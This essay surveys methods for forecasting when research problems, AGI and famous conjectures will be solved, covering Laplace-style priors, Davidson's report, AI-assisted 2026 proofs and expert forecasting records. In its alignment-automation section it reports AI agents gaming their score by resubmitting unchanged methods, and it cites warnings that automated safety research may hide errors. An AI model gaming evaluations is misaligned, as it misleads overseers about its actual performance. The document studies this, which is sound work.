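The answer also depends on how the estimator divides up time. If each trial lasts two years instead of one, the chance of success within ten years falls from 91 to 83 percent. If each lasts a month, it rises to 99 percent. Sevilla and Erdil remove this dependence in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (2022). After T years without success, they put the chance of no success in the next t years at 1/(1 + t/T), whatever the unit of time. But they warn that this version is also too optimistic when a solution should take a long time and the search has just begun. After one year of failure, it gives a 50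 percent chance of success in the second year.

### Davidson's four inputs

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving replaces Laplace's fixed assumptions with four inputs that the estimator chooses:

- the first-trial probability, or the chance of success assigned to the first trial
- the number of virtual successes, which controls how quickly failure lowers that chance
- the start date, from which the estimator counts failures
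- the trial, which can be a year or some other amount of effort

If the first-trial probability is 1/N, the number of virtual successes is v, and n trials have failed, the chance that the next one succeeds is

1/(N + n/v).

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1. For his central estimate for AGI, Davidson kept v at 1 but used a first-trial probability of 1/300. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost. He counted 64 years without success from 1956 to 2020, so the chance of AGI in the next year was 1/(300 + 64), or 1 in 364. The chance over the 16 years to 2036 was 16/379, or 4.2 percent.

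| First-trial probability | Chance in the first ten years | Chance for the next year, as of 2020 | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 1 in 66 | 20% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 1 in 164 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 3% | 1 in 364 | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1% | 1 in 1,064 | 1.5% |

Someone who expected a long search learns little from 64 years of failure. Their estimate of the chance of success in the next year falls from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, whereas under Laplace's rule it falls from 1 in 2 to 1 in 66. A low first-trial probability also makes the other inputs less important. If it is 1 in 300, moving the start date from 1956 to 2000 raises the chance of success by 2036 only from 4.2 to 4.8 percent.

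The number of virtual successes reflects how confident the estimator was in the initial yearly chance of success. If that chance was 1/100, fifty years of failure lower it to 1/150 with one virtual success, 1/600 with a tenth of one, and 1/105 with ten. Davidson considered the drop to 1/600 too large and the drop to 1/105 too small, and preferred to use between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes.

He chose the first-trial probability by looking at four reference classes:

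| Reference class | First-trial probability | How informative he found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/3,000 to 1/50, with 1/300 as a conservative estimate | Most |
| Major technologies that such fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
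| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

The first class included 11 past successes, which took a median of 75 years, and Davidson tried to allow for the failures it omits. The second limits the total number of breakthroughs, because applying a high figure to every ambitious project would imply far more breakthroughs than anyone expects. The figure for conjectures comes from the AI Impacts study.

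The first-trial probability of 1/300 can be read as a belief about a longer period. With one virtual success, it implies a 25 percent chance of AGI within a century and an even chance within 299 years. As a probability for the first year alone, it is open to reasonable objections. AI research had only one first year, so 1/300 does not describe how often anything happened, and if nobody could possibly have built AGI in 1956, the true figure was zero. Davidson concedes that a constant chance per trial is unrealistic, and he also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower chances in the early years, but after a few decades they agreed with the simpler model to within a factor of two.

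The reply makes the number meaningful, but an estimator still has to justify the 25 percent, and Davidson called all the arguments he drew from the reference classes fairly weak.

### Years, researchers or computing power

Counting calendar years gives a year with ten researchers the same weight as a year with ten thousand. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total number of researcher-years ever spent on AI. He used percentages because the effort required is uncertain by several orders of magnitude, which is also why a log-uniform prior is used for cost. If a field's total researcher-years grow by 4.3 percent a year, about the average for American research, each year contains about four trials. If they grow by 11 percent, roughly the growth rate of AI papers, each year contains more than ten.

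A third definition of a trial is a 1 percent increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system. The price of computing had fallen by a factor of about 100 billion since 1956, and Davidson expected falling prices and rising budgets to add many more trials by 2036.

| Trial | Low estimate for AGI by 2036 | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
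| 1% more computing power in the largest system | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The central estimate for computing power is high partly because Davidson gave substantial weight to a later start date, when researchers could first afford about as much computing power as the brain uses. He combined the three estimates by giving each a weight of 30 percent and putting the remaining 10 percent on AGI being impossible. This gave about an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1 to 18 percent, and a 20 percent chance by 2100.

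These forecasts date from March 2021. Davidson deliberately left out evidence about what AI systems could already do and how fast they were improving, and meant the result as a starting point to adjust. Anyone forecasting AGI now has over five more years of that evidence.

### The conjectures of 2026

In 2026 mathematicians and companies used AI to settle several famous problems within a few months. *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a mathematical map can be reversed. The model found it on a Sunday afternoon in July, and the proof-checking software Lean had confirmed it by the next morning. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports OpenAI's proof that the Navier-Stokes equations for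 fluids can break down and give infinite speeds.

*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) counts 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which limits how well computers can approximate the answers to many hard problems. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's models. The proof fills 17.4 million lines of Lean code (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*).

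| Problem | Open since | Date in 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance problem | 1946 | 20 May | Conjecture false |
| Jacobian conjecture | 1939 | 19 July | False |
| Navier-Stokes | 2000, as a prize problem | 8 September | The equations can break down |
| Unique Games Conjecture | 2002 | 6 October | True |
| Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture | 2009 | By 8 November | True |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | 20 November | True |
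| VP ≠ VNP | Late 1970s | 23 November | True |

The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) is about the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which rules out a class of quantum speed-ups. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of it on the same day.

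Under a constant hazard rate of 0.7 percent a year, a given problem has about a 0.24 percent chance of being resolved in the four months from 19 July to 20 November. The chance that the Jacobian conjecture, Navier-Stokes, the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis would all be resolved in that time is about 1 in 30 billion. But this figure greatly exaggerates how surprising the result is, because the four problems were chosen after they were resolved.

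A fairer test uses a list drawn up in advance. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven problems, and six were still open at the start of 2026. At least two of those six, Navier-Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, were solved that year. At the earlier rate of one solution in 26 years, the chance of two or more in a given year is about 1 in 1,400, and the chance of at least one such year in the 26 since 2000 is about 2 percent.

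The longer list in the table is stronger evidence, but only if the number of comparable problems is known. The chance of solving seven or more in a year was about 1 in 150,000 if there were 100 open problems of similar fame, and roughly 1 in 200 if there were 300. The table is far from complete, so these figures probably understate how unusual the year was. Counting how many of Sempere's 206 conjectures were resolved in 2026 would be a better test, since he fixed his list in 2022.

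The calculation also assumes that the solutions were independent, but they clearly had a common cause. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone of their own when they heard rumours of an AI proof. One solution, or even a rumour of one, can change how much effort goes into another.

### Counting effort instead of years

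Counting effort instead of calendar time removes most of the coincidence in the cluster of solutions. If AI gave every problem many years' worth of attention in a few months, an estimator should expect such a cluster. At the old hazard rate, solving seven of 100 problems takes about ten years, and solving two of six takes about 58 years. If the total effort in mathematics had been growing by 2 percent a year, in line with the number of new conjectures, then under Davidson's definition of a trial, AI would have had to increase all the effort ever spent on mathematics by about 23 percent to explain the first result, and to more than triple it to explain the second.

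The Erdős problems also show why attention matters. Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions, many of which few people ever worked on. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that 111 of them changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, when the list held nearly 1,000. That is more than 6 percent of the list a year, about ten times the AI Impacts rate, at a time when AI had not yet solved many of them. Some of the changes only recorded rediscovered older proofs, but how long these neglected problems had stayed open was evidently a poor guide to how hard they were.

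By early August 2026 the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones. In May a Google DeepMind team reported that its AI agent had solved 9 of the 353 problems it tried. At a rate of 0.7 percent a year, solving 9 of 353 problems would take just under four years.

However, an estimator in 2025 could not have predicted the cluster with this method without knowing how much human effort an hour of AI work was worth. The figures of 23 percent and threefold come from the solutions themselves, so they describe what happened without explaining it. They also differ greatly, which suggests either that luck was involved or that AI helped much more with some problems than with others. Quanta Magazine notes that most Erdős problems belong to number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have done best.

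Successive attempts are also not identical trials. Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* (August 2026) that Claude, Anthropic's model, had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had made progress on a related problem. Under Davidson's formula, that failure should have slightly lowered the chance for the next attempt, but the proof came three months later. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The formula treats the hazard rate per unit of effort as constant, but a better method or a more capable model can raise it.

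The new rate is hard to measure because companies announce the problems they solve but seldom say how many they tried. DeepMind's figures are useful because they include the failures. It solved 9 of the 353 problems it tried, a success rate of only 2.5 percent.

The new rate may not apply outside mathematics either. Lean can check a proof without an experiment, so extra reasoning can produce a confirmed solution within days. A fusion engineer who gets a promising design from an AI model still needs a neutron source to test the materials, and a drug developer still has to wait to see how patients respond to treatment.

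## How much faster research goes with more money, more people and AI

An estimator who counts effort instead of years still has to work out how much research an extra dollar or an extra researcher produces. Economists use a research production function for this, an equation that relates the speed of progress to the number of people working:

dA/dt = θ × R^λ × A^φ

Here A measures how far the field has got, for example by the number of transistors on a chip, and dA/dt is the speed at which A grows. R is the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, the speed less than doubles because they partly repeat one another's work. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects new progress. It is positive if earlier discoveries make later ones easier,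 and negative if researchers find the easy things first.

Suppose 100 researchers would finish a project in ten years. If the number of researchers stays constant, the duration is proportional to 1/R^λ.

| Researchers | No duplication (λ = 1) | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| 200 | 5 years | 5.9 years | 7.1 years |
| 400 | 2.5 years | 3.5 years | 5 years |

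With λ at 0.5, doubling the staff of a ten-year project saves less than three years and raises the total labor from 1,000 researcher-years to about 1,400. Halving the time takes four times the staff and doubles the total labor. Nobody has measured λ precisely, and it probably differs between fields. Dalton's assumption for neglected diseases is more pessimistic, with 1 percent more funding producing 0.35 percent more research. On that assumption, doubling the budget would shorten a ten-year project only to 7.8 years.

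φ affects how planners should read early results, though it does not change these proportions. Suppose the goal is to raise A from 1 to 4 with a constant staff, and φ is −1. A reaches 2.5, the halfway point, after 35 percent of the time. A planner who got there in three and a half years and assumed the same average pace would expect to finish in seven years, but the work would take ten.

The equation needs a measure of progress that rises gradually and a known target value for that measure. A one-off discovery often has neither, in which case the equation can still estimate how much research a budget buys, but not how much the discovery will need.

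### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best-known measurements of research productivity come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They defined it as a technology's growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, which they estimated by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker. If 1,000 researchers once raised crop yields by 2 percent a year and the same growth now takes 4,000, research productivity has fallen by three-quarters.

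Keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of chip density about every two years, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, which means research productivity has fallen by about 6.8 percent a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). Research on better corn and soybean seeds grew more than 23-fold between 1969 and 2009 without any lasting acceleration in yields. The effort devoted to new drugs grew about ninefold from 1970 to 2014, while approvals per researcher fell to about a fifth. The years of life saved per cancer trial rose until the mid-1980s and then declined.

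The main dispute is over how to measure research productivity. Bloom and colleagues count it as constant only if the same number of researchers produces the same percentage growth every year. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a commentary on the working paper, questions that benchmark. Chip density grew about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so each researcher was adding over 100,000 times as many transistors per chip at the end as at the start. With λ at 1 in the equation, the chip figures imply that φ is about 0.8. This means earlier progress made it easier to add transistors, but not by enough for a constant number of researchers to maintain the same percentage growth.

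If λ is 0.5, duplication means that 18 times as many researchers do only about 4.2 times as much useful work, and much of the apparent decline comes from crowding. *Below the Surface* (2026) adds that chipmakers face both physical limits and rising costs per unit of research, and that the two are hard to separate. The cause matters for budgeting because spreading the work over more years reduces crowding but doesn't remove a physical limit.

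Planners who want steady percentage growth should expect to need more people every decade, whichever yardstick is right for economic theory. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) reports that research productivity, measured by percentage growth, halves every 13 years for the US economy as a whole. A programme that assumes past growth will continue but keeps its staff constant will therefore probably fall behind schedule.

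### Cost curves

Engineers often extrapolate the trend in a technology's cost without counting researchers. Under the general form of Moore's law, the cost falls by the same percentage every year. Under Wright's law, which the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, it falls by the same percentage each time total production doubles. If that percentage is 20, a device that costs $100 after the first thousand units will cost $80 after two thousand and $64 after four thousand.

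Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested Moore's law on 53 technologies in *How predictable is technological progress?*. They modeled each year's cost as the previous year's cost, lowered by the average trend and then raised or lowered by a random shock. To estimate how large forecast errors should be, they used hindcasting, which means forecasting past years using only earlier data and comparing the forecasts with what happened. After they adjusted for how erratic each technology was, the errors for all the technologies followed roughly the same distribution.

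In the simplest version of the model, the typical error in the logarithm of cost after t years is

K × √(t + t²/m),

where K is the size of a typical yearly shock and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The t inside the root comes from shocks that have not happened yet, and t²/m comes from having measured the trend imperfectly. If K is 10 percent and m is 20, the forecast is typically off by about 10 percent after one year, by a factor of 1.5 after ten years and by a factor of 1.9 after twenty. Farmer and Lafond also allowed for good years tending to follow good years, which makes the errors larger.

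A funder deciding whether to build more units or wait needs to know if buying more brings the price down sooner. Wright's law implies that it does, while Moore's law implies that it makes no difference. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' forecast errors usually had the same sign and a similar size. We should expect this if production tends to grow at a steady rate, because both laws then predict nearly the same price trend. We therefore can't tell from the historical record whether subsidies would bring prices down faster.

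Planners can't draw either curve until somebody has made the product and recorded what it cost. They could extend the price of sequencing a DNA base from the 1980s onwards, but nobody has sold a unit of fusion electricity, so it has no price to extend. The technologies with long cost records are also the ones that worked. A cost curve can predict when a first success will come only if a method is known to work but is too expensive. For example, if a calculation would cost $1 billion today and its price falls by 30 percent a year, it will cost $1 million in about 19 years.

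### What AI proofs cost

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports an alignment research experiment in which an AI agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150. At those prices, the same money buys 37 times as many hours of AI work as human work. If an AI hour were worth as much as a human one and λ were 0.5, work would go about six times as fast, and a ten-year project would take about 1.6 years. If AI could do only half of the work, and the rest had to be done afterwards at the old speed, the project would take 5.8 years. The $4 covers only the use of the model, not the hardware for experiments.

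The clearest prices so far are for mathematics. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI published ten proofs in mathematics and theoretical computer science, on problems whose main results had not advanced for at least a decade. It said each cost less than $2,000 at the public price of one of its models. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) points out that the company did not disclose how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. If one attempt in ten succeeded, each proof cost about $20,000, counting the failed attempts. He also reports that Anthropic spent $100,000 on a search that found weaknesses in cryptography.

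The Navier-Stokes proof cost far more. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a group of about 10,000 agents that reached a solution about 88 hours after the first agents started. Checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. Work on this problem produced about 130 billion tokens, the small pieces of text in which models write, out of about 300 billion for all the problems OpenAI tried in the same effort. Willison calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At the same price, the Navier-Stokes share would be about $6.5 million. That fits the "millions of dollars" that OpenAI executives gave reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), though OpenAI used a stronger model with no public price.

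Which figure to use depends on what someone is estimating. The $6.5 million covers the successful search, and the $15 million also includes work on other problems. A funder who can't tell in advance which problem will be solved has to pay for all of them, as with failed drug candidates. OpenAI reported that the effort also solved a version of the related Euler problem, using nearly 100 agents for about 50 hours. It then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier-Stokes and gave them the Euler result to build on.

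These sums are marginal costs. They exclude the pay of OpenAI's staff, the cost of training the model, and nine decades of human work on the problem. An estimator in 2020 who knew that the proof would take $6.5 million of computing would still not have known when a model able to use that computing would exist.

### Faster tasks and faster progress

Evidence on whether AI already speeds up research as a whole is mixed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The tests mainly measure a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes in 50% of attempts. The horizon was about one hour in March 2025, and in November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers. It was doubling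 about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase per year.

A month earlier, Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Both findings can be true, because a tenfold longer time horizon is not a tenfold faster laboratory. If a share s of the work goes k times as fast and the rest is unchanged, the whole speeds up by a factor of

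1 / (1 − s + s/k).

If half the work is coding and AI makes coding ten times as fast, the whole project goes 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would only go twice as fast. Thomas Kwa of METR makes a similar argument about code output at Anthropic, although he says some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. They may instead run more experiments because the code takes less time to write. This helps, though each extra experiment is probably less useful than the ones they would have run anyway.

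Other evidence suggests a larger effect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this as a sign that AI may soon drive its own improvement. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR separated the effect of AI from that of more computing power or more staff. In late November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster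 Gemini releases* (2026). His claim is hard to reconcile with his company's October report, unless much changed in a few weeks or the two were based on different measures.

Controlled experiments would be more convincing, but AI has made them hard to run. In a trial with experienced software developers, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for developers who had also taken part in an earlier study, and 4 percent less for new recruits. The uncertainty range for each estimate included no effect. METR thinks the true speed-up could be much larger, because the developers and tasks that gain most from AI tend to drop out of an experiment that sometimes forbids it. Developers' own reports of large gains can't replace an experiment, because METR's earlier study found such reports quite unreliable.

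### Automating alignment research

Chen and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do one kind of alignment research from start to finish. They chose ten failures that public benchmarks measure, such as deception, flattery and invented facts. Five agents at a time, running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to fix one failure in a small open model. For up to 48 hours, each agent read the literature, proposed training methods, ran each one for about 30 minutes on one processor and received a score for it. The agents never saw the benchmark's test questions, and a separate program rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

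The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not been optimising and in models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours to develop each. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Five agents running for the full 48 hours cost about $960 in model use, less than the $1,200 one researcher would earn for eight hours.

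The comparison favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. A more informative result is that thirty runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. In another test, an agent spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a model slightly more capable than the agent. This raised that model's score on an automated behavioural audit to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released version after Anthropic's full alignment training.

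These results cover failures that someone had already noticed and built a test for. Models do much worse at deciding what to work on next. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for another researcher. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each score could be off by about ten percentage points, so the ranking of the models is unreliable.

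Baig and colleagues reached the human figure of 77 percent agreement by keeping only the judgements that researchers felt strongly about after discussion and the pairs of proposals with a clear gap in score. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time. On an ordinary pair of proposals, there may be no expert consensus for a model to match.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar weakness outside safety research. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals based on the literature available in 2025, and the benchmark compared them with what researchers in four fields published in 2026. The models chose much the same tasks and methods as the researchers but seldom the same concrete plans. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated the AI ones lower, above all on their chance of success. The proposals that matched no human paper, which could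 in principle have been better than the published work, were rated lowest.

### Why checkable work speeds up first

Developers train AI models by rewarding successful attempts, which is easy when a program can check the answer and hard when success is vague or takes years to appear. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) contrasts coding and mathematics, where this training has worked well, with choosing a new research direction. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

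Failed attempts cost less when a program can check the answers. Google DeepMind's agent solved about one in 40 of the Erdős problems it tried. Suppose each attempt costs $100. If a program checks the answers, each success costs about $4,000. If an expert at $150 an hour has to spend ten hours checking each attempt, that adds $60,000 per success, and cheaper AI will hardly lower the total.

Mistakes by the checker matter even more. Suppose the expert always recognises a correct answer but also accepts 5 percent of wrong ones. If one of 40 attempts is right, about two wrong answers will pass along with it, so about two-thirds of the accepted results will be false. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that automated alignment research could look compelling but contain critical errors that neither people nor AI notice, leaving developers confident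 that an unsafe system was safe. Even with automatic scoring, Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by luck.

Estimating a programme's duration therefore involves splitting it into parts according to how easily someone can check the work. Suppose a ten-year programme consists of four years of coding and analysis, three of experiments, and three of choosing directions and judging results, and that these cannot overlap.

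| Change | Coding | Experiments | Judgement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 3 years | 3 years | 10 years |
| Coding 10 times as fast | 0.4 | 3 | 3 | 6.4 years |
| Coding 100 times as fast | 0.04 | 3 | 3 | 6.04 years |
| Coding 10 times as fast, judgement twice | 0.4 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.9 years |

Once coding is ten times faster, doubling the speed of judgement saves four times as much time as making coding another ten times faster. The time spent on experiments could also change. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to predict which experiments will work, so that researchers run fewer long ones. But they also expect the harder alignment failures to appear only when a system has worked on its own for days, which would make each test longer than the 30-minute runs in their study.

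Faster coding also makes the forecast less certain in relative terms. If the judgement step could take from one to nine years, the original programme would take between 8 and 16 years, so the longest duration would be twice the shortest. With coding ten times as fast, the programme would take between 4.4 and 12.4 years, and the longest duration would be nearly three times the shortest.

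## How well experts and forecasting markets predict solution dates

Some estimation methods require guesses, such as how long the judgement step in a research programme will take or what the highest plausible cost is in the box model. Expert elicitation is the systematic collection of such guesses. An estimator can use it for these inputs, or can skip the other methods and ask people directly when a problem will be solved.

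### Ways of collecting judgement

The simplest method is to interview one expert. A careful interviewer asks for several dates, such as those by which the expert sees a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of a solution. The interviewer asks for the earliest and latest dates first, because people who begin with a best guess tend to stay close to it. A single expert can still be badly wrong about their own field. The mathematician Daniel Litt bet in 2025 that AI would not write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal, as Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* describes, but he had conceded by August 2026.

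The organiser of a survey asks many experts and usually reports the median, which a few extreme answers barely affect. The Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, adds repeated anonymous rounds. Experts answer separately, the organiser sends everyone the group's median and some of the reasons for unusual answers, and the experts answer again. Anonymity is meant to stop the group from deferring to its most senior or confident member. In their reviews of the experiments, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups beat a simple average of separate answers in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two.

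On a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, volunteers enter probabilities or dates, which they can revise at any time, and the site combines their forecasts. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests a 30 percent chance. These markets work poorly for distant events unless they pay interest on traders' money. If money earns 5 percent a year elsewhere, even a trader certain of an event should pay no more than 61 cents today for $1 in ten years.

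### Scoring a date

The usual measure of a probability forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 20 percent chance of a solution by 2030 scores 0.64 if the problem is solved by then and 0.04 if it is not. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. To score a whole distribution of dates, an assessor can treat it as a series of yes-or-no forecasts, one for each year.

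Judging a forecaster's calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, takes many outcomes. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster assigns a 70 percent chance to each of 20 independent events, anywhere from 10 to 18 of them could easily happen. A weather forecaster can collect 20 outcomes in three weeks, but someone who forecasts research 30 years ahead may have to wait decades for the first.

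Most forecasts that have been scored are therefore short-term. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about one million resolved questions on four platforms, where events happened about as often as the forecasts implied. The forecasts ranged from hours to years ahead. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which examines two large markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, groups all forecasts more than a month ahead into one category.

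Forecasters who predict well on questions about the near future may not do as well on longer-term ones. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began studying expert judgement in the 1980s, collected forecasts from 284 experts and found that their accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*).

Scoring forecasts too early also biases the results. Suppose a panel predicts dates for 20 discoveries over the next 40 years, and an assessor checks only those made in the first five. Those are the ones that came early, so the panel will look too pessimistic even if its dates were right on average. The assessor also has to count the discoveries that haven't been made yet.

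### The long-range record

In 1964 Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of RAND published a Delphi study in which about 80 experts, in six panels, dated future developments over four rounds. Some of the median dates can now be compared with events:

| Development | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| People land on the Moon | About 1970 | 1969 |
| Automated language translators | Early 1970s | Good general ones took about four decades longer |
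| Implanted artificial organs | Early 1980s | First permanent artificial heart in 1982 |
| Controlled fusion power | Mid-1980s | Not yet |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | Mid-1990s | Not yet |

The forecasts in the first and third rows are impressive, but the Moon landing already had a deadline and a budget. The scores also depend heavily on how the assessor interprets the wording. Crude translation programs existed in the 1960s, so a generous assessor could mark the translation forecast as correct. The fusion forecast was more clearly wrong. The panel expected fusion more than ten years before the date in ERDA's 1976 reference plan, and that date was itself far too early.

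In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), written for what is now Coefficient Giving, Luke Muehlhauser concluded that the evidence was too poor to show how accurate forecasts are when made ten or more years ahead. Most old forecasts were vague and gave no probabilities, and few people had scored them carefully. It is also hard to know how difficult the questions were, and a forecaster who is right 80 percent of the time may have predicted only obvious things.

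The available evaluations suggest that technology forecasts are much more accurate for information technology than for other fields, which offers little reassurance about forecasts for fusion or medicine. Richard Albright had judges rate 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had in 1967 called very likely by 2000. The judges considered about 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communications correct, but fewer than half in every other field. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) assessed forecasts from the 1990s of military technology in 2020. They rated overall accuracy as quite high, but much higher for information technology than for technologies with physical effects.

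Forecasting whether something will happen also seems to be easier than forecasting when. Shannon Fye and colleagues (2013) found that expert judgement produced the largest share of forecasts that eventually came true, while quantitative methods gave more accurate dates. Events happened earlier than forecast about as often as later, so forecasts are not always as optimistic as those of fusion researchers.

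Jing Meng and colleagues (2021) made the most direct comparison of experts with formulas. They took experts' past forecasts of the cost of six energy technologies, generated forecasts from Moore's law and Wright's law using only the data available at the time, and compared both with actual costs in 2019. The formulas' ranges contained the actual cost much more often, and their medians were closer. Nearly all the forecasts of both kinds underestimated how far costs would fall. The experts' main additional fault was that their ranges were too narrow. These results are only a partial argument against asking experts about open problems, which seldom have the cost records that the formulas need.

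Training can reduce such errors somewhat. In the forecasting tournaments Tetlock helped run for American intelligence agencies, about an hour of training in probability improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent on questions that mostly resolved within a year.

### The Millennium Prize Problems

Mathematics has provided a rare test of forecasts of solution dates, because people published estimates for the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problems shortly before AI helped solve two of them in 2026. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020), a Metaculus page by the user isinlor, showed several of these estimates in November 2025. Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* has an older forecast, which had closed by January 2025. In February 2026, Manifold's *Which Millenium Problems will be among the last 3 to be solved?* listed a play-money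 market price for 2026.

| Date of forecast | Forecasters | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| By January 2025 | 182 | 58% that another problem is solved before 2028 | Two solved in 2026 |
| November 2025 | 61 | Next problem: median September 2031 | September 2026 |
| November 2025 | 230 | 38% that AI solves the next one | AI solved it |
| November 2025 | 21 | Riemann hypothesis: median December 2059 | November 2026 |
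| February 2026 | Manifold traders | 8% that a problem is solved in 2026 | Two solved |

The crowd's date for the next solution was five years too late, and the outcome fell outside its central range of October 2028 to February 2036. It was still closer than a forecast based only on the historical record, since one solution in 25 years implies a median wait of about 17 years, or a date around 2043. The forecasters evidently gave some weight to AI, but too little.

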